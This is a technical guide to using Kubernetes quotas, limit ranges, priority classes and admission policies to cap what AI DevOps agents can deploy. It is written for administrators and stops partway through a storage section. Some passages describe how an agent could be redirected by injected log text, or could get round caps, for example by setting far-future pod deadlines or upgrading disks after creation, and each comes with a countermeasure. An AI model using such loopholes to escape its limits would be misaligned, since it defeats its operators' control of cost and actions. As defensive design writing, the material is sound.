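# Kubernetes resource quotas, limit ranges and priority classes as limits on DevOps agents

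## How an agent deploys to a Kubernetes cluster, and where limits apply

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software on a group of machines, called a cluster. An operator describes the programs that should be running, and Kubernetes places them on machines and replaces them when they fail. Some companies now give part of the operator's work to DevOps agents, which are AI systems that use tools and cluster credentials to inspect, deploy or repair software. An agent that can start programs can start too many of them, or very large ones, and the machines cost money even if the programs do nothing useful.

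Kubernetes has three built-in controls that can limit what an agent deploys. A ResourceQuota caps the total resources and the number of objects in one division of the cluster. A LimitRange sets default, minimum and maximum sizes for single containers, pods and storage claims. A PriorityClass names a priority number, which determines whose programs must make room for others when the cluster is full. All three predate DevOps agents. *Policies*, the Kubernetes documentation on quotas and limit ranges, presents quotas as a way to keep one team from taking more than its share when several teams use a fixed number of machines.

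The Kubernetes project released the current version, v1.37, on 26 August 2026. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 29, 2026* (2026) gives 16 December as the planned release date for v1.38.

### The parts of a cluster

A node is a physical or virtual machine in the cluster. Each program runs in a container, which packages it with the files it needs. A pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, is one or more containers placed together on one node.

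People usually create pods through a Deployment, an object that holds a pod template and the number of copies, or replicas, that should exist. Controllers are programs that compare this desired state with the actual one and create or delete pods until the two match. The scheduler chooses a node for each new pod. Controllers, the scheduler, people and agents all read and write the cluster's state through one program, the API server.

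A namespace is a named division of the cluster that holds objects such as pods and Deployments. Permissions, quotas and limit ranges can apply to a namespace. Cluster-scoped objects, such as nodes, PriorityClasses and namespaces themselves, do not belong to any namespace.

Each container can have a request and a limit for CPU and for memory. The request is the amount Kubernetes reserves when it places the pod, so an idle container that requests one core still prevents other pods from reserving that core. The limit is the most the running container may use. A container that reaches its CPU limit slows down, while one that exceeds its memory limit is usually killed. A container with neither a request nor a limit can use as much CPU and memory as the machine has.

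The running example is a namespace called `agent-dev`, which an administrator has set aside for one agent. Its quota allows 8 CPU cores and 32 GiB of memory in requests, 16 cores and 64 GiB in limits, 20 pods, 200 GiB of volumes, no GPUs and no load balancers. The agent wants to deploy a web service there and writes this description, or manifest:

```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
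  name: web
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  replicas: 12
  selector:
    matchLabels: {app: web}
  template:
    metadata:
      labels: {app: web}
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: web
        image: registry.example.com/web:1.4
        resources:
          requests: {cpu: "1", memory: 2Gi}
          limits: {cpu: "2", memory: 4Gi}
```

At one core each, twelve replicas request 12 cores, four more than the quota allows. The manifest is well-formed, and an agent that has never checked the quota has no reason to write it differently.

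### How the agent holds its access

The quickest setup is to run the agent on an engineer's laptop. The standard command-line tool, `kubectl`, reads a kubeconfig file, normally `~/.kube/config`, which holds the cluster's address and the engineer's credentials. Any program the engineer starts, including the agent, can usually read this file and so act with all of the engineer's permissions. The cluster's audit log then records the agent's actions under the engineer's name. If the engineer is a cluster administrator, the quota on `agent-dev` barely limits the agent, because the agent can use the same credentials to raise it.

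A service account, a Kubernetes identity for software, gives the agent an identity separate from any person's. The administrator can grant the account rights in only one namespace, revoke them without locking out a colleague, and find the agent's actions in the log. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design study on securing agents on Kubernetes, Podala Narasimha (2026) recommends a separate service account for every agent, with short-lived tokens for agents that need one.

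An agent often needs no Kubernetes credentials of its own. It can call a tool server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI systems discover and call tools. The tool server holds the credentials and makes the request. In the architecture that Podala Narasimha proposes, the agent's pod has no network route to the API server, and a gateway in front of the tool servers checks both the tool name and the arguments of each call. Unless the tool server passes on who made the request, every user acts with the server's own permissions, a flaw known as the confused deputy problem. To address this, the tool server can send Kubernetes impersonation headers, so that the API server applies the named user's permissions and logs both identities.

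The most indirect route is through Git. The agent opens a pull request against a repository of manifests, a person reviews and merges it, and a deployment system such as Argo CD or Flux applies the result. Git keeps a history of the change. But the request reaches the API server under the deployment system's account, which in many installations has rights across the whole cluster. The agent's narrow permissions therefore don't limit what the change can do.

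The deployment route therefore affects how effective a rule about identities is. It matters far less for a ResourceQuota or a LimitRange, because the API server applies these to every new pod in their namespace, whether the manifest came from a laptop, a tool server or a merged pull request.

### From the manifest to a running pod

Suppose the agent uses its own service account and sends the manifest to the API server as a "create" request. According to the Kubernetes documentation on API access, the server first authenticates the request by checking the token and deriving a username from it, and returns HTTP status 401 if this fails. It then authorizes the request, in most clusters through role-based access control (RBAC), which uses rules that state which identity may perform which action on which kind of object. A Role lists permissions within one namespace, and a RoleBinding grants them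 to an account. A ClusterRole and a ClusterRoleBinding do the same for the whole cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, permissions only add up and no rule can deny anything, so an administrator can restrict an agent only by granting it few permissions. A strict Role in `agent-dev` does not cancel permissions that a forgotten ClusterRoleBinding grants to the agent's account.

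RBAC determines whether this account may create Deployments in `agent-dev`, but it does not check the 12 replicas or the core that each one requests. Podala Narasimha gives the example that RBAC can allow or deny scaling, but cannot allow it while forbidding a scale of zero. RBAC also cannot set an upper limit on the number of replicas.

The next stage is admission control, where the API server checks the content of a write request, and may change it, after authorizing the request and before storing the object. A single refusal ends the request. Requests that only read objects skip admission control, so only RBAC restricts what an agent can read.

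Administrators can add their own admission rules with a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, a built-in rule that accepts or refuses a request according to the content of the object. The rule is a short expression in CEL, the Common Expression Language. Podala Narasimha prints one that applies to agents' service accounts and stops them from deleting Deployments or scaling them to zero. It contains no upper bound, but an administrator who worries about growth can add one in a line:

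```
!has(object.spec.replicas) || object.spec.replicas <= 10
```

Such a rule would reject the 12-replica Deployment. Without it, the request succeeds. LimitRange constraints apply to pods and storage claims, priority applies to pods, and the CPU and memory quotas apply to the pods' totals, so none of these limits takes effect before a pod exists. A quota can also cap the number of Deployments, but the quota on `agent-dev` does not. The API server checks that the object is well formed, stores it in its database and reports success to the agent.

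The Deployment controller then creates a ReplicaSet, an object that maintains a given number of identical pods, and the ReplicaSet controller sends a separate "create pod" request for each replica. Each request passes through authentication, authorization and admission again, this time under the controller's identity. Permission to create Deployments is therefore effectively permission to create pods. An admission rule that covers pods and matches only the agent's username will miss every pod that comes from a Deployment. The rule has to cover the Deployment itself, as Podala Narasimha's does, or apply to the whole namespace. It also has to cover the other objects that produce pods, such as Jobs, if the agent may create them.

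Admission has two phases. In the mutating phase, plugins may change the object; in the validating phase, they may only accept or refuse it. The v1.36 documentation that Kubernetes publishes assigns LimitRanger (the plugin that applies LimitRanges) and Priority to both phases and ResourceQuota to the validating phase alone. For a new pod in `agent-dev`, the steps that matter here run in this order:

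| Step | Phase | Effect on the pod |
|---|---|---|
| LimitRanger | mutating | Fills in missing requests and limits from the namespace's LimitRange |
| Priority | mutating | Writes the number that belongs to the pod's PriorityClass; refuses the pod if the class does not exist |
| Mutating webhooks | mutating | Let external programs change the pod, for example by adding a logging container |
| LimitRanger | validating | Refuses sizes outside the minimum, maximum or permitted ratio |
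| ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, then validating webhooks | validating | Refuse the pod if it breaks the administrator's own rules |
| ResourceQuota | validating | Refuses the pod if it would push the namespace's total over the quota; otherwise counts it |

That documentation lists its plugins alphabetically, so the running order here comes from Kubernetes' *package options*, the ordered list in the v1.28.9 source code from April 2024, and Oracle's *Compatibility Matrix*, which covers Oracle's managed clusters from v1.31 to v1.34. The two sources agree on these positions. Oracle warns that the order can differ between versions, though for these steps it stayed the same throughout that range. Priority also runs in the validating phase, after LimitRanger, but there it checks PriorityClass objects, not pods.

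Because ResourceQuota comes last, a pod without a stated size has already received its defaults, so the quota has a number to count. If a webhook has added a logging container, the quota counts that too. A pod that breaks some other rule fails before it uses any quota. The recorded usage can still be briefly wrong, because the API server may fail to store a pod after the quota has counted it. Kubernetes corrects this by recalculating usage afterwards.

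If the `agent-dev` namespace is empty, eight of the twelve pods are admitted. Together they request exactly 8 cores and have limits totaling 16. The API server refuses the ninth with status 403 and a message naming the quota. That message goes to the ReplicaSet controller, which records an event and tries again later. The agent received a success message for its Deployment, so it learns that pods are missing only if it checks the Deployment's status or the events. An agent that creates pods directly gets the 403, but RBAC refusals have the same code, so it has to read the message to tell whether it lacks permission or the pod would exceed the quota.

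After a pod passes admission, the scheduler looks for a node with enough unreserved CPU and memory to cover the pod's requests. Priority applies again here, because the scheduler takes higher-priority pods first and, if no node has room, may evict lower-priority ones, which is called preemption. A pod that still can't be placed stays pending. Many clusters run an autoscaler, software that adds nodes when pods can't be placed and removes idle ones. It responds to the pending pod by ordering another node from the cloud provider, so the agent's request increases the bill. The autoscaler does not check the quota, which was applied earlier and limits how much the namespace may request, not the type or price of the new node.

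The LimitRanger, Priority, ResourceQuota and ValidatingAdmissionPolicy admission plugins are on by default in Kubernetes v1.36, but LimitRanger and ResourceQuota enforce no limits in a namespace that has no LimitRange or ResourceQuota object. If an administrator creates or tightens these objects later, the change affects only new requests. Existing pods keep running at their old size, so somebody still has to delete what a runaway agent left behind.

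### Why the limits belong outside the model

If an administrator writes "never use more than eight cores" into the agent's instructions, the agent will probably comply most of the time. But the model receives that instruction as text, alongside log lines, tickets and tool descriptions that other people wrote, and language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. Someone who controls one log line may therefore be able to redirect an agent that reads it.

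Podala Narasimha concludes that the model "is not a security boundary", and that every control must hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent and chooses each of its tool calls. The study treats the Kubernetes control plane, the nodes' kernels, the policy engines, the gateway and the identity provider as trusted, but not the model, the agent's process, anything the agent reads or any code it generates. Podala Narasimha accepts that models are getting better at resisting such attacks, but argues that outside controls limit the damage from the failures that remain and keep working when a company swaps one model for another. That seems right for quotas in particular, since the API server adds up cores in the same way whatever the agent has read. The argument holds only as long as the agent's credentials cannot change the quota.

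Version 1.37 makes part of this easier to defend because admission policies can now load from files on the API server's disk, a feature that reached beta in that release. According to the Kubernetes release announcement, these policies apply as soon as the server starts and can protect the policies stored in the cluster from modification. An agent with stolen administrator credentials could not remove a file-based policy through the API. On a managed service, the cloud provider runs the API server, so customers can use the feature only if the provider offers it.

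One of the ten threats Podala Narasimha lists is "cascading or runaway action", in which an agent repeatedly restarts or rescales the same program, or starts so much work in parallel that it exhausts a quota or a budget. A wrong diagnosis or a feedback loop can cause this without an attacker, which is why Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice. That judgment is plausible, but it is not based on measurements, as the study reports no experiments.

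That study's overview of Kubernetes security mechanisms covers service accounts, RBAC, admission policies, sandboxes and network rules, but not ResourceQuota, LimitRange or PriorityClass. The study mentions an exhausted quota only as a harm. It is a harm when the agent shares a namespace with a team, because a runaway agent can use up the quota and keep the team from deploying anything. But if the agent has its own namespace, like `agent-dev`, the quota limits the damage to eight cores.

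A quota also doesn't limit how often an agent repeats an action. It caps what exists at one time, and if an agent restarts the same Deployment every minute, each restart ends with as many pods as before. For such loops, Podala Narasimha relies on rate limits at the gateway, budgets for the number of changes in a given period, and a circuit breaker that hands the problem to a person after repeated failed repairs.

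## ResourceQuota: counting CPU, memory and pods in a namespace

A ResourceQuota lists resources and sets a hard cap on the namespace's total for each one. The CPU, memory and pod entries for `agent-dev` look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: agent-quota
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  hard:
    requests.cpu: "8"
    requests.memory: 32Gi
    limits.cpu: "16"
    limits.memory: 64Gi
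    pods: "20"
```

The administrator writes only the spec of a ResourceQuota object, and Kubernetes adds the status. According to the Kubernetes API reference, `spec.hard` holds the caps the administrator wants, `status.hard` holds the caps in force, and `status.used` holds the usage observed so far.

When a request would create a pod or enlarge one, the API server works out how much the request adds to each total. The request passes only if the following holds for every quota *q* that matches the pod, and for every resource *r* that *q* caps and the request increases:

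```
used(q, r) + increase(r) <= hard(q, r)
```

Kubernetes refuses the whole request if it would exceed any quota limit, but pods can fill a quota exactly. If a namespace has two quotas, both apply, so with caps of 8 and 100 cores, the pods' combined total can't exceed 8. Someone who can create quotas but can't edit or delete existing ones can therefore only tighten the limits.

An early version of OpenShift, Red Hat's Kubernetes distribution, did not restrict quota checks to the resources that a request increases. In a Red Hat Bugzilla report, a tester set a quota of three services (network addresses for groups of pods) where four already existed. The API server then refused a new pod, even though a pod adds no service. The tester argued that the quota should block only requests that push a total further over its cap, and Kubernetes now works this way.

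### From a request to a new total

The ResourceQuota admission plugin does this work inside the API server. For a pod, it goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the quotas in the pod's namespace. If there are none, the pod normally passes.
2. It keeps the quotas that match the pod. If one of them caps CPU or memory and the pod declares no amount for it, the plugin refuses the pod.
3. It computes the increase. For a new pod this is everything the pod declares. For an update it is the new amount minus the old one, and a reduction counts as zero.
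4. It adds the increase to `status.used` and compares the sum with `status.hard`.
5. If every sum fits, it writes the new totals to `status.used`. Only then does the API server store the pod.

Updates matter more now that a pod's CPU and memory are no longer fixed for its lifetime. Resizing a running pod became stable in v1.35. In v1.36, resizing the total shared by all of a pod's containers moved to beta (Kubernetes, 2026). If an agent starts a pod at 0.75 cores and later raises it to 2, the extra 1.25 cores must also fit under the cap, so the agent can't get around the quota by starting small and growing.

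Step 5 has to work even if many requests arrive at once. Suppose nine pods of 0.75 cores each are running, so the recorded use is 6.75 cores. Two API servers then each receive a request for another such pod. Each server reads 6.75, computes 7.5 and finds that the pod fits. If both servers admitted their pods, the true total would be 8.25.

A version number on the quota object prevents this. Each write to `status.used` includes the version it is based on and fails if the object has changed since, a technique called compare-and-swap. After the faster server records 7.5, the slower server's write fails, so it reads the quota again, computes 8.25 and refuses its pod. Kubernetes' *Admission control plugin*, the original design document for quotas, says the bottleneck this creates is intentional. It recommends keeping all of a namespace's caps in one quota object, so that each request updates only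 one record. To ease the bottleneck further, the plugin handles related requests in batches where it can, according to the Kubernetes package documentation.

An agent can't get past the cap by sending hundreds of requests in the same second, which is the most useful property of the design for an administrator worried about a runaway agent.

### How Kubernetes corrects the record

The plugin only raises the recorded use. It receives requests to delete pods, but at that point the deletion could still fail. A separate program, the resource quota controller, lowers the record afterwards by counting what exists.

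According to Kubernetes' source file *resource_quota_controller.go* (2014), the controller responds to a change that may free quota, such as a deletion, by recounting the quotas that track that kind of object. It also recounts every quota in the cluster on a timer. If a count differs from the recorded figure, the controller writes the new one to `status.used`.

If the API server fails to store a pod that the plugin has already counted, no deletion follows to prompt a recount, so the count stays wrong until the timer triggers one. Red Hat Bugzilla's *Quota usage increases when request>limit and return to the original status* describes a case in which a pod's request exceeded its limit. The plugin counted the pod, the API server then rejected it as invalid, and the recorded use stayed too high for about five minutes. In July 2017 a tester confirmed a fix for this cause. The quota plugin now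 refuses the pod itself and leaves the recorded use at zero.

Both delays err on the safe side. Recorded usage rises before a pod exists and falls after the pod is gone, so the namespace may briefly get less than its quota.

New and edited quotas also take effect after a delay, but this one can let through pods that the quota should block. The plugin compares usage with `status.hard`, and the controller copies the caps into that field from `spec.hard`. The controller puts new and edited quotas in a separate queue so that they don't wait behind routine recounts. Until it processes an edited quota, the old caps apply, and a new quota has no caps in force until then. A script that creates a namespace, a quota and an agent's permissions in quick succession may therefore let the agent's first pods through unchecked, and the quota will not remove them later. The script should wait until the quota's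 status shows the caps before it grants the agent any permissions.

### What each entry counts

| Entry | What Kubernetes adds up | Cap in `agent-dev` |
|---|---|---|
| `requests.cpu` | CPU requests of all unfinished pods | 8 cores |
| `requests.memory` | Memory requests of all unfinished pods | 32 GiB |
| `limits.cpu` | CPU limits of all unfinished pods | 16 cores |
| `limits.memory` | Memory limits of all unfinished pods | 64 GiB |
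| `pods` | Number of unfinished pods | 20 |
| `count/pods` | Number of pod objects, finished or not | none |

The shorter names `cpu` and `memory` mean the same as `requests.cpu` and `requests.memory`. A quota that sets only `cpu: "8"` therefore caps the namespace's total CPU requests but not its limits, so its pods can together use more than eight cores.

A pod stops counting toward the quota when it finishes, meaning its phase is Succeeded or Failed. A pod that keeps crashing and restarting has not finished, so it still counts. Under Kubernetes' *package core*, a pod also stops counting once it is deleted and its grace period for shutting down has run out. Otherwise, pods stuck on a lost machine could use up the quota and keep an application from starting replacements. However, if the machine has only lost its network connection, the old pod may still be running uncounted while its replacement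 counts toward the quota.

The difference between `pods` and `count/pods` matters when an agent runs many short tasks. Suppose it starts 500 test runs one after another, each in its own pod, and keeps the finished pods so that it can read their logs. The usage counted under `pods` never goes above one, but all 500 objects remain in the cluster's database. If `count/pods` had been capped at 100, the API server would have refused the 101st. The `pods` entry protects the machines and the supply of pod network addresses, and `count/pods` protects the database. The `agent-dev` quota has only `pods`, so an administrator who expects the agent to run batch work should add `count/pods`. Once that cap is reached, the agent or a cleanup rule has to delete finished pods before the agent can start new ones.

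The CPU and memory entries also require each new pod to have a request if the quota caps requests, and a limit if it caps limits. According to the design document, a container with a limit and no request gets a request equal to the limit, so setting the limit is enough for both. If a container sets neither, the quota has no size to count, and the API server refuses the pod. Agents often write manifests without a `resources` block, since Kubernetes doesn't require one in namespaces without such a quota. In `agent-dev`, a Deployment like that would get no pods unless a LimitRange filled in default sizes first.

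### Declared amounts and actual use

None of these entries measures what a program really consumes, so ten idle pods take as much of the quota as ten busy ones.

The design document gives two reasons for counting this way. It says that users should be charged only for the capacity the scheduler reserves for them, and that actual use is too volatile to track. This reasoning holds up well for admission control, and a check at creation time has no measurements of use to rely on anyway.

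The gap between requests and actual use can be large. The design document takes a quota of 4 CPUs, which at that time covered requests alone, and fills it with three pods:

| Pod | Request | Limit | Counted against the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The requests add up to 4 CPUs, which is exactly the quota, but the limits add up to 9, so the pods can use up to 9 CPUs if the machines have idle capacity.

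A badly sized manifest can widen this gap much further. If the quota caps only requests, an agent could start 20 pods that each request 0.01 cores and have no CPU limit. Together they would count as only 0.2 cores against the quota, but each could use every idle core on its machine. The harm to other pods on the machine is moderate, because when pods compete for CPU time, the operating system divides it roughly in proportion to their requests. Excessive memory use is worse, because a machine can't take memory back from a program without stopping it, and a quota doesn't keep pods from different namespaces on separate machines.

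The `limits.cpu` and `limits.memory` entries close this gap. Kubernetes' *Resource Quota*, a later design proposal, introduced them for administrators who do not trust users to choose sensible limits. An AI agent is such a user. In `agent-dev`, every pod must now declare limits, and these can't total more than 16 cores and 64 GiB. The agent's pods can still burst to twice what they reserve. If that is too much, the administrator can lower `limits.cpu` to 8, so that the pods can never use more than eight cores between them, but then they can't borrow idle capacity. A LimitRange can also restrict the ratio of limit to request in each container.

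A pod counts against the quota from the moment the API server admits it, even if it can't start because no machine has room for it or the cluster doesn't have the kind of machine it requires. In *Deferred ResourceQuota Validation and Usage Tracking*, Chekrygin (2025) shows a namespace where two pods that have never started use up the whole CPU quota, so the API server refuses a third that could have run immediately. An agent that specifies one wrong node label can block its own later pods in this way.

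Chekrygin proposes moving the CPU and memory check to the scheduler, which would count a pod only when assigning it to a machine. Pods over the quota would wait instead of failing. That would suit batch work but weaken the quota as a limit on an agent. Chekrygin acknowledges that several pods could pass the check before the recorded usage is updated, and that anyone allowed to assign pods directly to machines could bypass it. Chekrygin also warns that autoscalers may treat every waiting pod as a sign of too few machines. An agent's excess pods could then lead an autoscaler to add machines for them, which the current check prevents by refusing the pods. The v1.36 documentation still describes the check at admission.

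### Twelve replicas under eight cores

With one core per replica, only eight of the agent's twelve web pods fitted. Suppose the agent now lowers the CPU request to 0.75 cores and sends the Deployment again to an empty namespace. If it leaves the CPU limit at 2 cores, it still gets only eight pods, because eight limits of 2 cores use up the 16 cores of `limits.cpu`. So it lowers the limit to 1 core as well, and keeps 2 GiB and 4 GiB for memory:

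| Entry | Per pod | 10 pods | 11 pods | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `requests.cpu` | 0.75 | 7.5 | **8.25** | 8 |
| `limits.cpu` | 1 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| `requests.memory` | 2 GiB | 20 GiB | 22 GiB | 32 GiB |
| `limits.memory` | 4 GiB | 40 GiB | 44 GiB | 64 GiB |
| `pods` | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 |

Ten pods start. Kubernetes rejects the eleventh because it would exceed one entry in the quota by a quarter of a core. Half a core of the quota stays unused because another pod wouldn't fit in it.

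As before, the API server reports success for the Deployment and sends the 403 refusal to the ReplicaSet controller. A dry run, in which the API server checks a request without storing anything, would also succeed, because it creates no pods to check. The controller's event looks something like this:

```
Error creating: pods "web-..." is forbidden: exceeded quota: agent-quota,
requested: requests.cpu=750m, used: requests.cpu=7500m, limited: requests.cpu=8
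```

Kubernetes writes fractions of a core in thousandths, so `750m` is 0.75 cores. The message contains everything needed to work out the problem, but most people look elsewhere first. In *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise from iximiuz Labs, a memory quota stops a Deployment at two of its five pods. The list of pods shows two healthy pods and no errors, because the other three were never created. The explanation appears only in the ReplicaSet's events.

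The administrator can make this easier by giving the agent's account permission to read ResourceQuotas, ReplicaSets and events in `agent-dev`. Reading the ResourceQuotas lets the agent compare its manifest with the remaining quota before submitting it.

### Rolling updates in a full namespace

A quota that is large enough to run an application may be too small to update it. When someone changes a Deployment's pod template, Kubernetes replaces the old pods gradually. `maxSurge` sets how many extra pods may exist during the update, and `maxUnavailable` sets how many replicas may be missing. Both default to 25%, which is three pods for a Deployment of twelve.

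A Deployment with ten replicas of 0.75 cores each can fit its quota but fail to update. Many teams set `maxUnavailable` to 0 so that an update never reduces capacity, which means Kubernetes has to start a new pod before it removes an old one. The new pod would bring the total to 8.25 cores, over the quota, so the API server rejects it and the update stalls. The old version keeps serving users, so there is no outage, but any security fix in the new version isn't deployed. After ten minutes, by default, Kubernetes marks the Deployment as failing to progress, but it doesn't undo the change.

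If `maxUnavailable` is 1, Kubernetes may remove an old pod first. That pod still counts against the quota while it shuts down, and Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* gives a default grace period of 30 seconds for this. Once the pod has stopped and the controller has recounted, the total is 6.75 cores and a new pod fits, so the update proceeds one pod at a time.

The twelve-replica Deployment is a harder case, because two of its pods are already missing. Kubernetes measures availability against the twelve replicas in the manifest, not the ten that exist:

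| `maxUnavailable` | Pods that must stay available | Result with ten pods running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | Stuck |
| 1 | 11 | Stuck |
| 2 | 10 | Stuck |
| 3 (the default) | 9 | Replaces one pod at a time, ending with ten new pods |

The two missing pods count toward the permitted absences, so only a value of 3 or more allows a working pod to be removed. An agent that ignores the missing pods because the website works may find days later that it can't deploy a fix.

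The administrator can prevent this by leaving room for the surge. The number of replicas plus `maxSurge`, multiplied by the size of one pod, should stay within every cap. Nine replicas with a surge of one need 7.5 cores at the peak and can update without losing capacity. If there is no spare room, `maxUnavailable` has to be at least 1, and the replicas themselves have to fit within the quota.

### Lowering a quota, and promising too much

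Suppose the agent is running its ten pods and the administrator lowers `requests.cpu` from 8 to 4. The quota's status then shows 7.5 cores used out of 4, but all ten pods keep running because a lowered quota affects only new requests.

The new cap takes effect when pods need replacing. If a machine fails and two of the ten pods are lost, the total drops to 6 cores, and the API server refuses both replacements because even one would raise the total to 6.75, above the cap of 4. The application shrinks with each failure until five pods are left, using 3.75 cores. Lowering the quota is therefore a poor way to cut use in an emergency, since the excess pods keep running and the application may break later, at an unplanned moment. To reduce use at once, the administrator has to scale the Deployment down to five replicas or delete it. Lowering the quota first keeps the agent from scaling it back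 up.

A quota also doesn't reserve anything. Caps are absolute numbers, and Kubernetes doesn't compare them with the size of the cluster. An administrator can give six namespaces a quota of 8 cores each on a cluster with 40, and Kubernetes will accept all six. The first five namespaces to fill their quotas get their cores, and pods in the sixth wait for a machine even though their quota has room. The Kubernetes documentation describes this as first come, first served. An agent that deploys within seconds, at any hour, will tend to get the cores first.

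The remedy is to keep the sum of the request caps below the cluster's capacity. In the documentation's example, one team gets 10 of a cluster's 16 cores and 20 of its 32 GiB of memory, another gets 4 cores and 10 GiB, and the rest is held in reserve. This works only if every namespace has a quota, since a single namespace without one can take the reserve and more. It also wastes capacity whenever a team uses less than its share, so many administrators set quotas that add up to more than the cluster has and rely on priorities to settle conflicts. Adding machines doesn't raise any quota, so the agent's limit stays the same when the cluster grows.

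### Quotas for only some pods

A quota applies to all pods in its namespace unless it has a scope, which limits it to pods of a certain kind. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* lists seven scopes, one of which selects pods by PriorityClass. Four others form two pairs of opposites, `BestEffort` with `NotBestEffort` and `Terminating` with `NotTerminating`. A quota with several scopes applies only to pods that match all of them.

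`BestEffort` is a quality-of-service class, which Kubernetes derives from the CPU and memory requests and limits in a pod's spec. A pod is Guaranteed if every container has CPU and memory limits equal to its requests, BestEffort if no container sets any CPU or memory requests or limits, and Burstable otherwise. The `NotBestEffort` scope covers Guaranteed and Burstable pods. A quota with the `BestEffort` scope can cap only the number of pods, because BestEffort pods have no requests or limits to add up.

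These scopes make no difference in `agent-dev`, because the unscoped quota already rejects pods that don't declare a size. They matter if an administrator gives the CPU and memory quota the `NotBestEffort` scope, perhaps to let people run small tools without declaring sizes. Pods that declare nothing are then exempt from the CPU and memory caps, and each can use any idle CPU and memory on its machine. A second quota with the `BestEffort` scope can limit these pods to a low number, or to zero.

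The name `Terminating` is misleading. It doesn't refer to pods that are shutting down, but to pods with a deadline in the field `activeDeadlineSeconds`, after which Kubernetes stops them. `NotTerminating` covers pods without one. An administrator can use the pair to keep an agent's services from crowding out its short tasks:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: long-running
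  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  hard:
    requests.cpu: "6"
  scopes: ["NotTerminating"]
```

Together with the main quota, this lets services request at most 6 of the 8 cores and leaves at least 2 for pods with a deadline. A Job, the object for tasks that run to completion, has its own deadline field, but the scope depends only on the field in the pod, so the Job's pod template needs the deadline too.

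Any number counts as a deadline, including one that lies ten years ahead. An agent could give a permanent program such a deadline and run it on the cores meant for short tasks. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy on pods in the namespace can set a maximum, here one hour:

```
!has(object.spec.activeDeadlineSeconds) || object.spec.activeDeadlineSeconds <= 3600
```

Kubernetes also lets a user add a deadline to a running pod. At the next recount the pod moves to the other scope, even if this puts that scope's quota over its cap. If the namespace had only the two scoped quotas, an agent with permission to update pods could free up room for more services this way. The unscoped quota prevents that, because its total stays the same whichever scope a pod falls under.

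A pod can have an anti-affinity rule, which keeps it away from certain other pods, including pods in other namespaces. According to the documentation, a single pod with such a rule can keep pods from all other namespaces out of a failure domain, such as a whole data center zone. The pod may use almost no CPU or memory, so limits on those resources may not prevent this. A quota with the `CrossNamespacePodAffinity` scope and `pods: "0"` makes the API server refuse any pod in `agent-dev` whose affinity or anti-affinity rules name other namespaces.

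## Quotas on storage, GPUs, load balancers and object counts

CPU and memory are only part of what an agent can use up. The other caps on `agent-dev` go into the same quota object:

```yaml
    requests.storage: 200Gi
    requests.example.com/gpu: "0"
    services.loadbalancers: "0"
```

`example.com/gpu` stands for a GPU vendor's resource name, such as `nvidia.com/gpu`. Kubernetes adds up these amounts the same way it adds up cores. A resource that the quota doesn't list has no cap, so blocking GPUs requires an explicit quota of zero. None of the three lines is quite enough by itself.

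### Volumes and volume claims

Data that should survive a pod goes on a persistent volume, usually a disk that the cloud provider creates and bills for. The agent gets one by creating a PersistentVolumeClaim, or volume claim, which states a size and a StorageClass. A StorageClass is a cluster-scoped object that describes a kind of disk, for example a slow, cheap one or a fast, expensive one. Kubernetes offers four quota entries for volume claims:

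| Entry | What it caps |
|---|---|
| `requests.storage` | Total size of all volume claims |
| `persistentvolumeclaims` | Number of volume claims |
| `<class>.storageclass.storage.k8s.io/requests.storage` | Total size of the claims in one StorageClass |
| `<class>.storageclass.storage.k8s.io/persistentvolumeclaims` | Number of claims in one StorageClass |

As with CPU, the declared amount counts, so an empty 50 GiB disk uses 50 GiB of the quota.

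If `requests.storage` is the only storage quota, the agent can claim all 200 GiB from the most expensive class. In a cluster with the classes `standard` and `fast`, the administrator can cap the fast class by adding `fast.storageclass.storage.k8s.io/requests.storage: 20Gi`. A 20 GiB claim for a fast disk then uses up that cap and leaves 180 GiB of the total for standard disks.

A 200 GiB storage quota alone would allow 200 claims of 1 GiB each. If the provider's smallest disk is 10 GiB, the company would pay for 2,000 GiB. A cap of ten claims keeps the difference between requested and billed storage small.

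Each per-class entry names one class, so a class that the administrator installs later has no cap of its own, and the agent could use its whole 200 GiB there. The API server's configuration file can prevent this. *package resourcequota*, the documentation of the quota plugin's settings, describes a list of resources that nobody may use without a quota that covers them, and gives storage from any StorageClass as its example. With that setting, the API server refuses a storage claim if the namespace has no quota entry for the claim's class. Customers of a managed service often can't edit this file, so they have to add a zero entry for the new class to the agent's quota before they install the class.

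### Faster disks of the same size

Two disks of equal size can differ in price because one is faster. A VolumeAttributesClass is a cluster-scoped object that describes properties such as speed, and a user can switch a volume to a different VolumeAttributesClass while the volume is in use. The agent could therefore make a disk more expensive without changing its size or StorageClass.

A quota can select volume claims by this class, with a scope that Kubernetes lists as stable in the v1.36 documentation. The following quota keeps the agent from using a class called `premium`:

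```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: no-premium-disks
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  hard:
    persistentvolumeclaims: "0"
  scopeSelector:
    matchExpressions:
    - scopeName: VolumeAttributesClass
      operator: In
      values: ["premium"]
```

Kubernetes checks three fields of a claim to match it to this scope: the class the user has set, the class the volume has now, and the class it is changing to. The agent therefore can't avoid the cap by creating an ordinary disk and upgrading it later. If the operator is `Exists` and there is no `values` line, the quota covers every VolumeAttributesClass, including any added later. The scope can cap the number and total size of claims but not their speed, so an administrator who wants to allow some fast disks has to limit how many gigabytes may be fast.

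### Disks that outlive their workload

Suppose the agent tests a database by creating a Deployment and a 20 GiB volume claim, and afterwards deletes only the Deployment. This frees the cores and memory in the quota, but the claim still counts against storage. After ten such tests, ten idle disks use up the 200 GiB, and the API server refuses the eleventh claim. The quota prevents more idle disks, but the provider keeps billing for the first ten.

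Kubernetes v1.37 makes idle disks easier to find. Each volume claim can now carry a condition called `Unused`, a beta feature that is on by default in Kubernetes from this release:

```yaml
status:
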